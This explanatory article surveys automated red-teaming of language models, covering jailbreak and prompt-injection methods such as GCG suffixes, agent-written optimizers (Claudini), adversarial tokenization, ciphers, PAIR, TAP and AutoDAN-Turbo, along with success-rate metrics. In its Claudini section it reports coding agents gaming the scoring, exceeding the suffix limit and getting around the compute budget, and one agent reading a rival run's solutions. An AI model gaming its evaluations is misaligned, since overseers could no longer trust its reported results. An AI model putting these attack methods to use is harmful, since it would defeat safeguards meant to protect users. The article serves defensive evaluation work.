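# Prompt-engineering, token-manipulation and red-teaming agents in automated searches for language-model vulnerabilities

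## The three kinds of attacking agent and how success is measured

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it under controlled conditions to find out how it can fail. The term comes from simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended and repaired the weak points. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary evaluation of a model to running routine tests on code, and red-teaming to discovering new bugs, for which someone then writes new tests. In a language model, a bug is a behavior, such as a chatbot explaining how to commit a crime although its developer trained it to refuse, or an assistant with access to a mailbox forwarding private messages to a stranger.

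At first people did most of this work by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, noted that early jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse) took a lot of manual effort to design, and that providers could often patch them easily. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of more than 120 papers, describe writing varied attack prompts by hand as tedious, and every new version of a model requires more of it. Programs do much of this work instead. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes one operator who used an agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's model Llama Scout in about three hours.

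A stored list of prompts that once worked would be even cheaper, but it is a weak test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defenses, most of which had shown attack success near zero in their original evaluations. Most of the defenses then failed more than 90% of the time. Against two of them, stored attacks from a benchmark had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while a search that adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. People were still the strongest attackers in that study, and in a contest with over 500 participants, they broke every scenario. They were also expensive, and the case for automation in 2025 rested more on scale and repeatability than on skill.

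### The attack loop

Automated attackers that adapt to their target run some version of the same loop. The loop starts with a goal, usually a description of something the target should not do. The attacker writes an input, and the target, which is the model under test or an agent built on it, replies. A judge decides whether the reply meets the goal. If it does not, the attacker revises the input and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The attacker and the judge can each be a program or a model.

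In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), an attacking language model receives a description of the harmful behavior and pursues it through one conversation of at most ten rounds. The loop stops at the first success, so the attacker only receives verdicts of failure from the judge and has to infer what to change from the target's replies. When the defense's output filter blocks a reply, the attacker sees a refusal instead, as an outsider would. The attacker also needed an explicit instruction to stick to the goal. Without one, it would turn a request to argue for a position into a request to rebut it, the target would comply with this harmless version, and the judge would correctly record a failure.

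The loop is general enough that Nasr and colleagues use it to describe numerical optimization, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human trial and error. Lin and colleagues describe automated attacks as searches with three parts: a space of possible inputs, a goal, and an operation that turns one input into the next. The operation may use a language model to rewrite the input, or it may replace a single token, one of the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

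How well an attacker can revise its attempts depends on its access to the target. With white-box access, it has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box services that return the probabilities of possible next tokens, which can show that a failed attempt came close, from those that return only the finished text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds a gray-box level for partial knowledge, such as knowing the target's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its tools. An attacker without access to a commercial model's weights can still develop an attack on an open model and try it on the commercial one. If the attack works there too, researchers say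 it transfers.

The rules of a test also determine what the attacker may change. In tests of a plain chatbot, this is normally the user's message. An agent can be attacked in more ways because it plans, calls tools and acts on the results. Shahriar and colleagues list attackers that write to an agent's memory, publish a page the agent will retrieve, control a tool it calls, or send it messages under the guise of cooperation between agents. A low success rate for an attacker confined to the chat window is therefore poor evidence that an agent that reads the open web is secure.

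### What each kind of agent changes

A prompt-engineering agent changes the wording, framing or argument of a request while keeping it readable. It may place the request inside a story, give the target a role to play, or argue that an answer would serve a good purpose. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it needs only black-box access to the target. The agent looks for requests that the target refuses when they are stated plainly but grants in another setting. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4, a model from 2023, in which rewriting requests around a persona raised their success rate from less than 1% to more than 40%.

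A token-manipulation agent changes the tokens, spelling or encoding of the input. Some swap characters or write the request in a cipher, which capable models can often read but keyword-based safeguards miss. Others append a string of tokens found by numerical optimization, which may look like noise to a person. This optimization works best with gradients, which require white-box access, while character swaps require only a chat window. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still found gradient methods unreliable on language models, because text comes in discrete units and a small edit can change a model's behavior unpredictably.

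A red-teaming agent pursues a goal over many steps. It runs inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The agent can probe the target, pick a method, read the result and switch to another method. It can also change what it alters from step to step. For example, it may reword a request, then encode it, and later edit a document that the target will open. This makes it suited to finding weaknesses that take several steps to reach, such as a harmful chain of tool calls in which each call looks innocent.

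These categories are based on function, and real programs can fit more than one. They resemble the five types of attack that Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, listed in 2023: token manipulation, gradient-based attacks, jailbreak prompting, human red-teaming and model red-teaming. Weng listed gradient-based attacks separately because they need white-box access, and used "token manipulation" for small edits, such as swapping in synonyms, that preserve a text's meaning. A token-manipulation agent as defined above may do either. Weng also placed encodings such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, under jailbreak prompting. That choice is defensible because a person who encodes a request is still composing a prompt, but a definition based on spelling and encoding would class Base64 as token manipulation. Translation into a rare language is just as hard to classify. The agents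 that Help Net Security describes use encodings, personas and translation in the same campaign.

Two of the best-known systems divide the work by stage of the loop rather than among these three agents. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) has one agent that builds a library of attacks from research papers and another that tests the target with them. The framework in *AgenticRed* (2026) provides for an attacker, a feedback agent and an optimizer. The attacker in either system could use readable or encoded prompts. Dividing attackers by function helps predict what a test will miss. Lin and colleagues observe that automated searches scale well but often lack diversity. An attacker that only rewrites sentences, for example, will not discover that the target obeys requests written in cipher. This is why it helps to pool attackers and to measure technique coverage, the share of a fixed list of attack techniques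 that succeed at least once against the target.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

All three kinds of agent can attempt either a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by who the adversary is. In a jailbreak, the adversary is the user, who wants something the developer trained the model to withhold. A prompt injection uses text to make the model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorize.

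An injection is direct when the person talking to the model types it, for instance to make a company's support bot drop its task and reveal its confidential instructions. It is indirect when someone plants it in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email, or a résumé with white text on a white background. In that case, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. Injections tend to hurt particular people, through leaked data, altered files or emails that nobody approved, while jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public.

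Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against injections, because the requested act may be harmless. For example, an assistant may be asked to send an email, which is a normal task and is wrong only because an attacker planted the instruction. The model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell them apart. The two categories can also overlap, as when a planted instruction asks for content that the model would normally refuse.

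The judge's task also changes, from reading the reply in a chatbot jailbreak to checking what the target did in an attack on an agent. *T-MAP* (2026), a method for red-teaming agents, counts an attack as successful only when the target uses its tools to carry out the harmful goal, not when it just produces alarming text.

### Success per attempt and success within a budget

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form it is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. If an attacker makes one attempt in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds in two, the ASR is 2%. Many papers report something else under the same name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually give the share of goals an attacker reached, however many attempts each goal took. ASR@k makes the allowance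 explicit: it is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. (The notation varies. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), "ASR@4" refers to a harm score of at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.)

The two measures can lie far apart. Suppose that each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

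1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2% and k = 50, this gives 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Raising k to 150, with the same attack and target, gives about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the attack has the same chance of working in every scenario, but real scenarios differ. Suppose the attack works 20% of the time in ten of 100 scenarios and never in the other ninety. The average per attempt is again 2%, yet after 50 attempts the attacker has broken about ten scenarios instead of 64. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this variation by assuming that the chances across scenarios follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of unbroken scenarios then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α is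 small when the attack almost never works in many of the scenarios, and the success rate then climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per scenario, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The method still assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker that revises its input after each failure violates that assumption, so its success rate over many attempts has to be measured directly.

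Success rates rise at different speeds as attacks get more attempts, so the number of attempts allowed can decide which attack looks better. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random small alterations of the prompt did worse than a rival method on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. A rewriting attack with up to 25 replies per request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for an attack built on nested fiction, which had one reply. When each could have at most five replies, the fiction attack had a 66% success rate and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole difference.

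Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison. One method scored 89% and its competitor 31%, but the first figure came from the best of 392 replies per request and the second from a single reply. With 392 attempts, even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

An attack that makes many attempts therefore has to beat simply repeating the request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B with no attack applied. Their model judge found no successes with one try per request. With 100 tries per request, it found at least one success for half of them, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. In a similar experiment on another set of requests, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% with 50 tries each, close to the 88% that an earlier evaluation had reported for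 the best of 17 jailbreak methods. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two evaluations used different judges and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous. But it is enough to show that readers can learn little about either the attack or the target from a success rate without knowing the number of attempts, even before accounting for the judge's errors.

Attackers allowed the same number of attempts can use very different numbers of queries. By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG, an attack that optimizes a short string of tokens, runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, and an evaluation may record all 256,000 queries as a single attempt. Some researchers therefore report effort as well. *SIR* (2026), a method for attacking agents that operate computers, gives the average number of rounds to the first success, and needed about half as many as a competing method. That average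 leaves out every task the attacker never broke, so an attacker that succeeds only on easy tasks can look better than it is. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) avoids this problem by counting each failure as if it had used the full budget. With five attempts allowed, an attacker that succeeds on its second attempt in one scenario and fails in another averages 3.5 attempts.

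## Token manipulation in GCG and Claudini

The best-known token-manipulation attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a short string of tokens, called the suffix. An optimizer then changes the suffix one token at a time to make the target model more likely to comply. *MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that use ciphers, describes GCG as weaker against newer models. But many later optimizers are variations on it, including some that AI agents have written.

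### How GCG searches

GCG needs a number that shows whether a change to the suffix has helped. It uses the loss

L = −log p(desired reply | request + suffix),

where p is the probability that the target gives the desired reply. A lower loss means a likelier reply, and a loss of zero would mean certainty. A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so the loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the reply.

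The desired reply is only a short opening phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues did not specify a full answer because a request has many possible answers and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. An agreeable first word alone would not be enough, since a suffix could elicit it by changing the request to a harmless one.

A model like Llama has about 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps, and running the target model on each would take far too long. GCG instead computes a gradient, which estimates in one calculation how each swap would change the loss. The estimates are rough because the gradient treats the choice of token at each position as if it could vary smoothly, while a real swap replaces one token entirely with another.

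GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. In each of the 500 iterations in the original experiments, it took the 256 most promising tokens for each position, picked 512 of the resulting 5,120 swaps at random, and ran the target model on each to get the true loss. It then made the swap with the lowest loss and computed a new gradient for the next iteration.

As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary consists of six symbols, A to F, and the suffix starts as A A A with a loss of 5.0. There are 15 possible swaps. The gradient shortlists two for each position, and GCG tests three of those six:

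| Swap | Loss the gradient predicts | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to C | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Position 2 to F | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Position 3 to B | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The swap predicted to reduce the loss most increases it, so GCG chooses the swap at position 2, and the suffix becomes A F A. With natural logarithms, the probability of the desired reply rises from e^(−5.0), about 0.7%, to e^(−3.9), about 2%.

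AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, worked in almost the same way, but it chose one position first and tested swaps only there. This restriction made it much less successful. When the goal was to make the target output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% and 3% with the same number of candidates per iteration.

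The same search can also produce one suffix for many requests. GCG sums the losses for several requests and adds a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2.

### Sending the suffix to another model

The search requires the target's weights. To attack commercial models, Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on several open models at once and sent the same text to the closed ones. The best of three short suffixes got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47% of requests, GPT-4 with 35% and Claude 2 with 2%. (GPT-4 complied with 8% without any suffix.) Joining the three into one long suffix raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 80% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24%, often because the model could not interpret the input. The highest rates come from trying all four suffixes on each request and counting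 a success if any worked, which gave 87% for GPT-3.5 but still only 2% for Claude 2.

Zou, Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary for general readers, that nobody has fully explained why a string that looks like noise works on a model it was not optimized against. The attack may have worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. More optimization did not reliably improve transfer. In one run, transfer improved during the first half and then declined while the loss on the open models kept falling, a sign that the suffix was fitting peculiarities of those models.

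Some early work also used a crude judge. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed GCG's published code in counting an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of phrases, most of them typical of refusals. This test counts a rambling, useless reply as a success and a harmful reply that includes the word "illegal" as a failure.

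### Claudini: agents that write the optimizer

Over the next three years, researchers published dozens of refinements of GCG and alternatives to it. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave this work to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent repeatedly studied the existing methods and results, wrote a new optimizer, measured its performance and saved the code. AutoRISE and AgenticRed apply a similar idea to prompt-level strategies, whereas the agents in *Claudini* rewrote the numerical search itself.

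The agents had a library of 33 earlier methods from 2019 to 2026. Some swap tokens as GCG does. Others optimize a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually turn it into real tokens, and a few use no gradients. Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the parts specific to jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals, to compare the optimizers alone. A method that ranks low in their tests may therefore still be a good jailbreak in its original form.

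Every method had the same compute budget per attack, measured in arithmetic operations, which avoids the problem of comparing attackers that make very different numbers of queries. The study estimates that running a model with N parameters over t tokens takes 2Nt operations, and that computing gradients takes another 4Nt. Each attack in the main comparison had a budget of 10^17 operations, enough for about 71,000 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model over 100 tokens, or about 140 iterations of GCG with 512 candidates each.

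In one series of experiments, the agents had to find a suffix that would make a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, output a random sequence of tokens. Unlike a jailbreak target, a random sequence has no meaning, so tricks for getting around refusals don't help and only a better search can lower the loss. The model served as a surrogate for developing methods to use against other models.

The table below gives the average loss per token on random sequences that the agents had not seen during development. The last column converts this loss to a typical probability for each desired token. The baseline is the strongest earlier method, a descendant of GCG, with its settings tuned over 100 trials of Optuna, a standard program for that purpose.

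| Who designed the optimizer | Loss on new sequences | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 2.10 | 12% |
| Earlier method, tuned | 2.45 | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | 3% |
| Earlier method, untuned | 4.02 | 2% |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model running on a $20 subscription, did as well as Claude on a $200 one, although each run also needed five data-center GPUs. GPT-5.5 reached an even lower loss of 0.04 in another version by taking a shortcut. Within eight attempts, it found that the suffix was long enough to contain the desired sequence, so it started the search with the answer already in the input. The rules allowed this, but it was useless for developing a better optimizer, and the researchers told it to stop.

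Panfilov and colleagues then tested the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection by separating the user's instructions from untrusted material. Each of the 50 test tasks was harmless and contained an injected instruction to output a fixed word. The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 tasks, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 41 (82%). GPT-5.5's best version succeeded in 46 (92%), only five more than the earlier method. Its shortcut version did worse than the earlier method, despite having the lowest loss in the development task. On the 8B version of the target, Kimi's method had a 92% success rate and Claude's had 84%.

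This transfer differs from GCG's. Zou and colleagues sent a finished suffix to a model whose weights they did not have. *Claudini* transferred the optimizer, which ran on Meta-SecAlign with full access to its weights and produced new suffixes for it. The result shows that the agents had found a good general search method, and it is strong evidence for developers who test models whose weights they hold. It does not show that an outsider could break a closed model 100% of the time.

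The 100% success rate may overstate what an attacker could achieve, even with the weights, because the experiment fed token numbers directly to the target. An attacker who plants an injection on a web page can only supply text, and some of the suffixes would split into different tokens when written out and read back in, so they might stop working. The injection also only asked the model to print a word, which is harmless but a reasonable measure of whether it obeyed the wrong instruction.

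The other main result concerns GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether text violates a policy. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best agent-designed method succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The agents developed their methods on the safeguard model itself, so this tested the methods on new requests but not on an unfamiliar model. The paper gives inconsistent figures for one of these methods, 75% in the results table and 40% in an appendix. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version.

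The two best agent-designed methods beat earlier methods on average, but not on every model. Across five open models, they had an average loss of 1.85 on random sequences, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method, but most of that lead came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG had a loss of 3.05, while both agent-designed methods had losses above 4. On Gemma-2-2B, an earlier method called ADC beat them both without any tuning. Someone testing a new model would do better to run several optimizers than to rely on the one with the best average.

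### Recombination and invention

Panfilov and colleagues concluded that the agents had produced no fundamentally new algorithm. The history of Claude's 124 versions on random sequences supports this. The first large improvement came from combining ADC, which narrows a mixture of tokens at each position down to one, with a gradient-scaling method taken from a refinement of GCG. After tuning, this combination reached a loss of 0.54. A later version changed how the program added up the losses from parallel searches, and 46 further variants, which differed only in their settings, lowered the loss to 0.12. Kimi independently arrived at the same combination of ADC and gradient scaling.

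Most versions only adjusted settings. Claude came closest to new ideas when tuning stopped helping and it added ways to escape dead ends. For example, when a search stalled, the code returned to the best state so far, changed some tokens at random and continued from there. Even this resembles iterated local search, a technique already in optimization handbooks in 2003.

One way to test for invention is to start agents without the library, as Panfilov and colleagues did in runs that began with GCG alone. Such a test is hard to keep clean. In one run, the Codex agent found that a Claude Code run was competing for the same GPUs, read Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped it and restarted from an earlier point. Even a clean run could not settle whether an agent had invented its method, because the model may have learned about published attacks during training.

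The setup may also have discouraged invention. Each experiment had to be a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea, look at why it failed and change course. Panfilov and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, which is plausible, but they did not test a less restrictive setup. For someone evaluating a defense, the origin of the ideas matters less than the strength of the attacks. Agents with public methods and modest subscriptions produced stronger attacks than the published ones, so GCG with its default settings is an easy test for a defense to pass.

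Agents running these searches also need monitoring because they can exploit the scoring. In a run against the safeguard model, Claude began to do this after about 95 versions, when it had run out of legitimate improvements. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points and got around the compute budget by starting each run from the previous run's best result. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, and these versions would have looked like the breakthrough if held-out tests had not shown that they did not do well.

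### Unusual tokenizations

Some token manipulation needs no gradients. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) keeps the text of a request the same and changes only where one token ends and the next begins. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts the same text the same way every time. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. If every possible piece were in the vocabulary, a word of n letters could be cut in 2^(n−1) ways, which is 64 for "penguin". A whole sentence has an enormous number of possible tokenizations, and training normally uses only one of them.

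Geh and colleagues tested whether models still understand text tokenized in unusual ways by giving three small open models 15 multiple-choice questions in many random tokenizations. Accuracy declined gradually as the token boundaries moved further from the usual ones, so the models could still understand text with a few unusual boundaries. The researchers then wrote a search that starts with the usual tokenization of a harmful request, tries small changes to the boundaries, and keeps the change that makes the desired reply most likely. The search has the same objective as GCG and needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

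They scored replies with StrongREJECT, a judge that gives 0 to a refusal or useless answer and up to 1 for a full, relevant one. On Llama 3, the new attack raised the average score on a standard set of harmful requests from 0.02 with the usual tokenization to 0.28, while GCG reached 0.07. The results on the other two models were less impressive. On Gemma 2, the new attack scored 0.15, slightly below GCG and far below the 0.43 scored by AutoDAN, a method that evolves text around the request.

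On OLMo 2, AutoDAN scored 0.24 and unusual tokenization 0.21, but together they scored 0.67. On Llama 3, adding AutoDAN's text to the tokenization attack lowered its score from 0.28 to 0.10. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training had included known jailbreaks. If so, the model may have recognized AutoDAN's wording despite the unusual tokenization.

The same altered requests also got past separate models that classify requests as safe or unsafe, even though the search had optimized the tokenization for the chat model. Llama Guard missed 3% of the harmful requests with the usual tokenization and 16% with the altered one. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 53% to 63%, but this is weaker evidence because it already missed about half of the requests with the usual tokenization.

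A service can easily block this attack by accepting only text and splitting it into tokens itself. A service that accepts tokens can convert them to text and back, but that conversion is imperfect because different tokens sometimes stand for the same text, and some users need direct access to tokens. People who run an open model on their own machines can still feed it any tokens they like. Geh and colleagues argue that fixing the weakness in the model itself may require safety training during pretraining, when the model acquires most of its knowledge of language.

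### Ciphers as a learned choice

A cipher changes the text itself, so the result can be entered in an ordinary chat window. *MetaCipher* uses several language-model agents to encode the words that make a request recognizably harmful, leaving the rest readable. Some of its 21 ciphers replace letters, while others rearrange them, point to positions in another text, or describe the hidden word in a hint. The hints are close to prompt engineering, but like the other ciphers, they require the target model to recover a word that does not appear in its usual form.

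The system learns which cipher to try by keeping a table of each cipher's value for each target and category of request. It tends to choose ciphers with high values. After each reply, a judge assigns a reward: 1 for a success, 0.5 for an answer on the right subject that is too general, 0 for a refusal, and −1 if the target misread the cipher, a sign that it could not use that cipher at all. The reward updates the value of that cipher and, to a lesser extent, of ciphers that have worked on similar requests. Earlier judges often recorded only success or failure.

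Chen and colleagues first tried all 21 ciphers on 520 requests and 12 targets, which were leading models in May 2025. Most individual ciphers succeeded on fewer than 70% of requests. But with all 21 tried on each request, at least one worked for more than 93% of requests on every model without built-in reasoning, and for 45% on the most resistant model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With learned selection on another 100 requests, success rose from 35% on the first attempt to 60% within ten on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 43% to 68% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

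Much of this success came from having many ciphers rather than from learning to choose among them. In an experiment on Falcon3-10B, a small open model, choosing the next cipher at random succeeded on 72% of requests, and the full learning system succeeded on 83%. On another open model, the figures were 71% and 78%. All of these targets are now old, so the percentages describe mid-2025 models and cannot be carried over to those of late 2026.

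### Why safeguards miss what the model understands

Pretraining exposes a model to enormous amounts of text, including misspellings, codes and words split in unusual places. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, most of it ordinary text with ordinary tokenization. Geh and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to understand many forms of a request but to refuse only some of them. A filter can also miss unusual forms if it was trained on similarly ordinary text or if it looks for particular words.

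An attack that disguises a request has to stay within this gap. With too little disguise, the safeguards detect the request, and with too much, the target can no longer interpret it. Both studies found signs of this. Chen and colleagues suggest that very simple ciphers tend to be refused and very complicated ones misread. When Geh and colleagues tried random tokenizations of one harmful request on Llama 3, scores rose as the tokenizations became more unusual and then fell again.

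Greater capability could therefore help attackers or defenders. A better model can decode more ciphers, which gives an attacker more ciphers to use, but it can also reason about what it has decoded. In the *MetaCipher* experiments, most reasoning models, though not DeepSeek's R1, were harder to break than the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models that decode the request in their reasoning and then reject it.

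GCG fits this explanation less well, because its request stays readable and a filter that reads only the request could still catch it. Safety training had missed the combination of a familiar request with a strange string after it. A suffix optimized on 25 requests also worked on new ones, which suggests that it exploits a general weakness in how the target refuses, although the experiments do not show what that weakness is.

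### Access, readability and transfer

The most obvious limit of these optimizers is that they need the model's weights. This affects outsiders more than developers, who have the weights of their own models. *Claudini* makes the attacks stronger but still needs the weights. Tokenization attacks need slightly less access, since they use only probabilities and a way to submit tokens, but many commercial services do not offer these. *MetaCipher* needs no weights and only about ten queries per request, although it lacks the gradient's detailed information about which changes are promising.

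Unreadable text is another weakness, because a filter can flag strings that no person would write. In *Claudini*, the suffixes against GPT-OSS-Safeguard were mostly gibberish. Those against Meta-SecAlign often contained fragments of readable instructions, at least in the examples that Panfilov and colleagues selected, even though the search did not reward readability. They cite earlier work that found the same with other adversarially trained models. These fragments could make the strings harder to filter, but the optimizers were not designed to evade a filter, and a model combined with a filter would be harder to attack. Unusual tokenizations avoid the problem because the text looks normal when written out, while ciphers avoid only part of it because an encoded word stands out in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

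Recent work has done the least to improve how well finished strings transfer to closed models, which was GCG's most surprising and least dependable result. The agents in *Claudini* found better ways to search, but better searches do not necessarily produce strings that work on other models. GCG's strings transferred less well when it ran for too long. In 2023, a person could make up for much of this poor transfer by rewording requests. On GPT-3.5, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that the suffixes had failed on, and nearly all of them then worked.

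## Prompt engineering in PAIR and PIMiner

A prompt-engineering agent automates the rewording that Zou's colleague did by hand. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used a second language model to do this rewording. They called their method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Most later attackers of this kind follow its pattern, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes PAIR as a general template for red-teaming.

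### PAIR's loop

PAIR runs the usual attack loop with readable prompts. After each failure, the attacker model receives its prompt, the target's answer and the judge's verdict, then writes a short assessment of what to improve before writing a new prompt. The attacker's context includes the whole history of the search, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, with no record of having just refused a similar one.

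Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches for each request and stopped each after three prompts, which allowed at most 90 queries. The attacker's instructions suggested one of three framings: role-play, a logical argument or the endorsement of an authority. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR had a success rate of 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It mostly failed against Llama 2 (4%) and two early Claude models (3% and 0%). Successful searches averaged between 10 and 56 queries, depending on the target, which is far fewer than GCG needs.

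The judge was Llama Guard, which the researchers had checked against human labels on 100 replies. It missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies. The missed jailbreaks make PAIR look weaker than it was. The false alarms could make it look stronger, because a single one in 90 tries is enough to count the search as a success, but PAIR's 0% success rate on one Claude model suggests that Llama Guard rarely flagged plain refusals.

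Much of PAIR's success came from restarting the search many times, and revision mattered less than the name Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement implies. Most successes came from the first or second prompt in a search, and searches of more than 50 prompts did worse because the attacker model kept producing repetitive prompts.

### TAP's branches and a worked example

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several revisions of each prompt. Before these reach the target, an evaluator model discards any that no longer ask for the same thing. The evaluator then scores each of the target's answers from 1 to 10, where 10 is a success. If none scores 10, the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026),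 which describes a later extension of TAP, calls this a beam search, the standard name for a search that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no discarding.

The invented search below has a harmless goal. The target's instructions contain a placeholder word that the target should not reveal. The attacker writes three versions in each round and keeps the best one.

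| Round | Change to the request | Target's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims authority | Refuses | 1 |
| 1 | Sets up a role-play | Plays along but withholds the word | 5 |
| 1 | Asks about passwords in general | None, because the evaluator discards this version | – |
| 2 | Makes the role-play longer | Plays along but withholds the word | 4 |
| 2 | Changes the character | Refuses | 2 |
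| 2 | Adds a reason for needing the word | Gives the word | 10 |

This search takes five queries. A PAIR search that started with the claim of authority would have had only two more prompts to switch to role-play and then add a reason.

In TAP's experiments, which ran for at most ten rounds, the attacker wrote four revisions of each prompt and the search kept up to ten prompts per round. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. Branching accounted for most of the gain, since TAP's success rate fell to 48% when the attacker wrote only one revision per prompt. Without the check for off-topic prompts, TAP's success rate was 72% and it used more than twice as many queries. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can crowd out useful ones when the search keeps only ten. On Claude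 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used about twice as many queries, so some of its lead may come from the extra attempts.

### AutoDAN-Turbo's store of strategies

PAIR and TAP start each request without using anything from earlier ones. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a library of strategies that can be reused across requests, where a strategy is text that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it. To find strategies, the system compares two attempts from its log. If one scored higher, a summarizer model names and defines the difference and saves the better prompt as an example. In the search above, the step from 5 to 10 would become an entry for role-play combined with a reason. The summarizer is guessing, because two prompts can differ in several ways and the system doesn't test which difference raised the score.

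The library files each entry under an embedding of the target's reply to the weaker prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When a target later gives a similar reply, the system looks up the closest entries and picks those with the largest gains in score. The attacker uses a very strong strategy as it is and combines moderately strong ones. If all the retrieved strategies are weak, it is instructed to avoid them and try something else.

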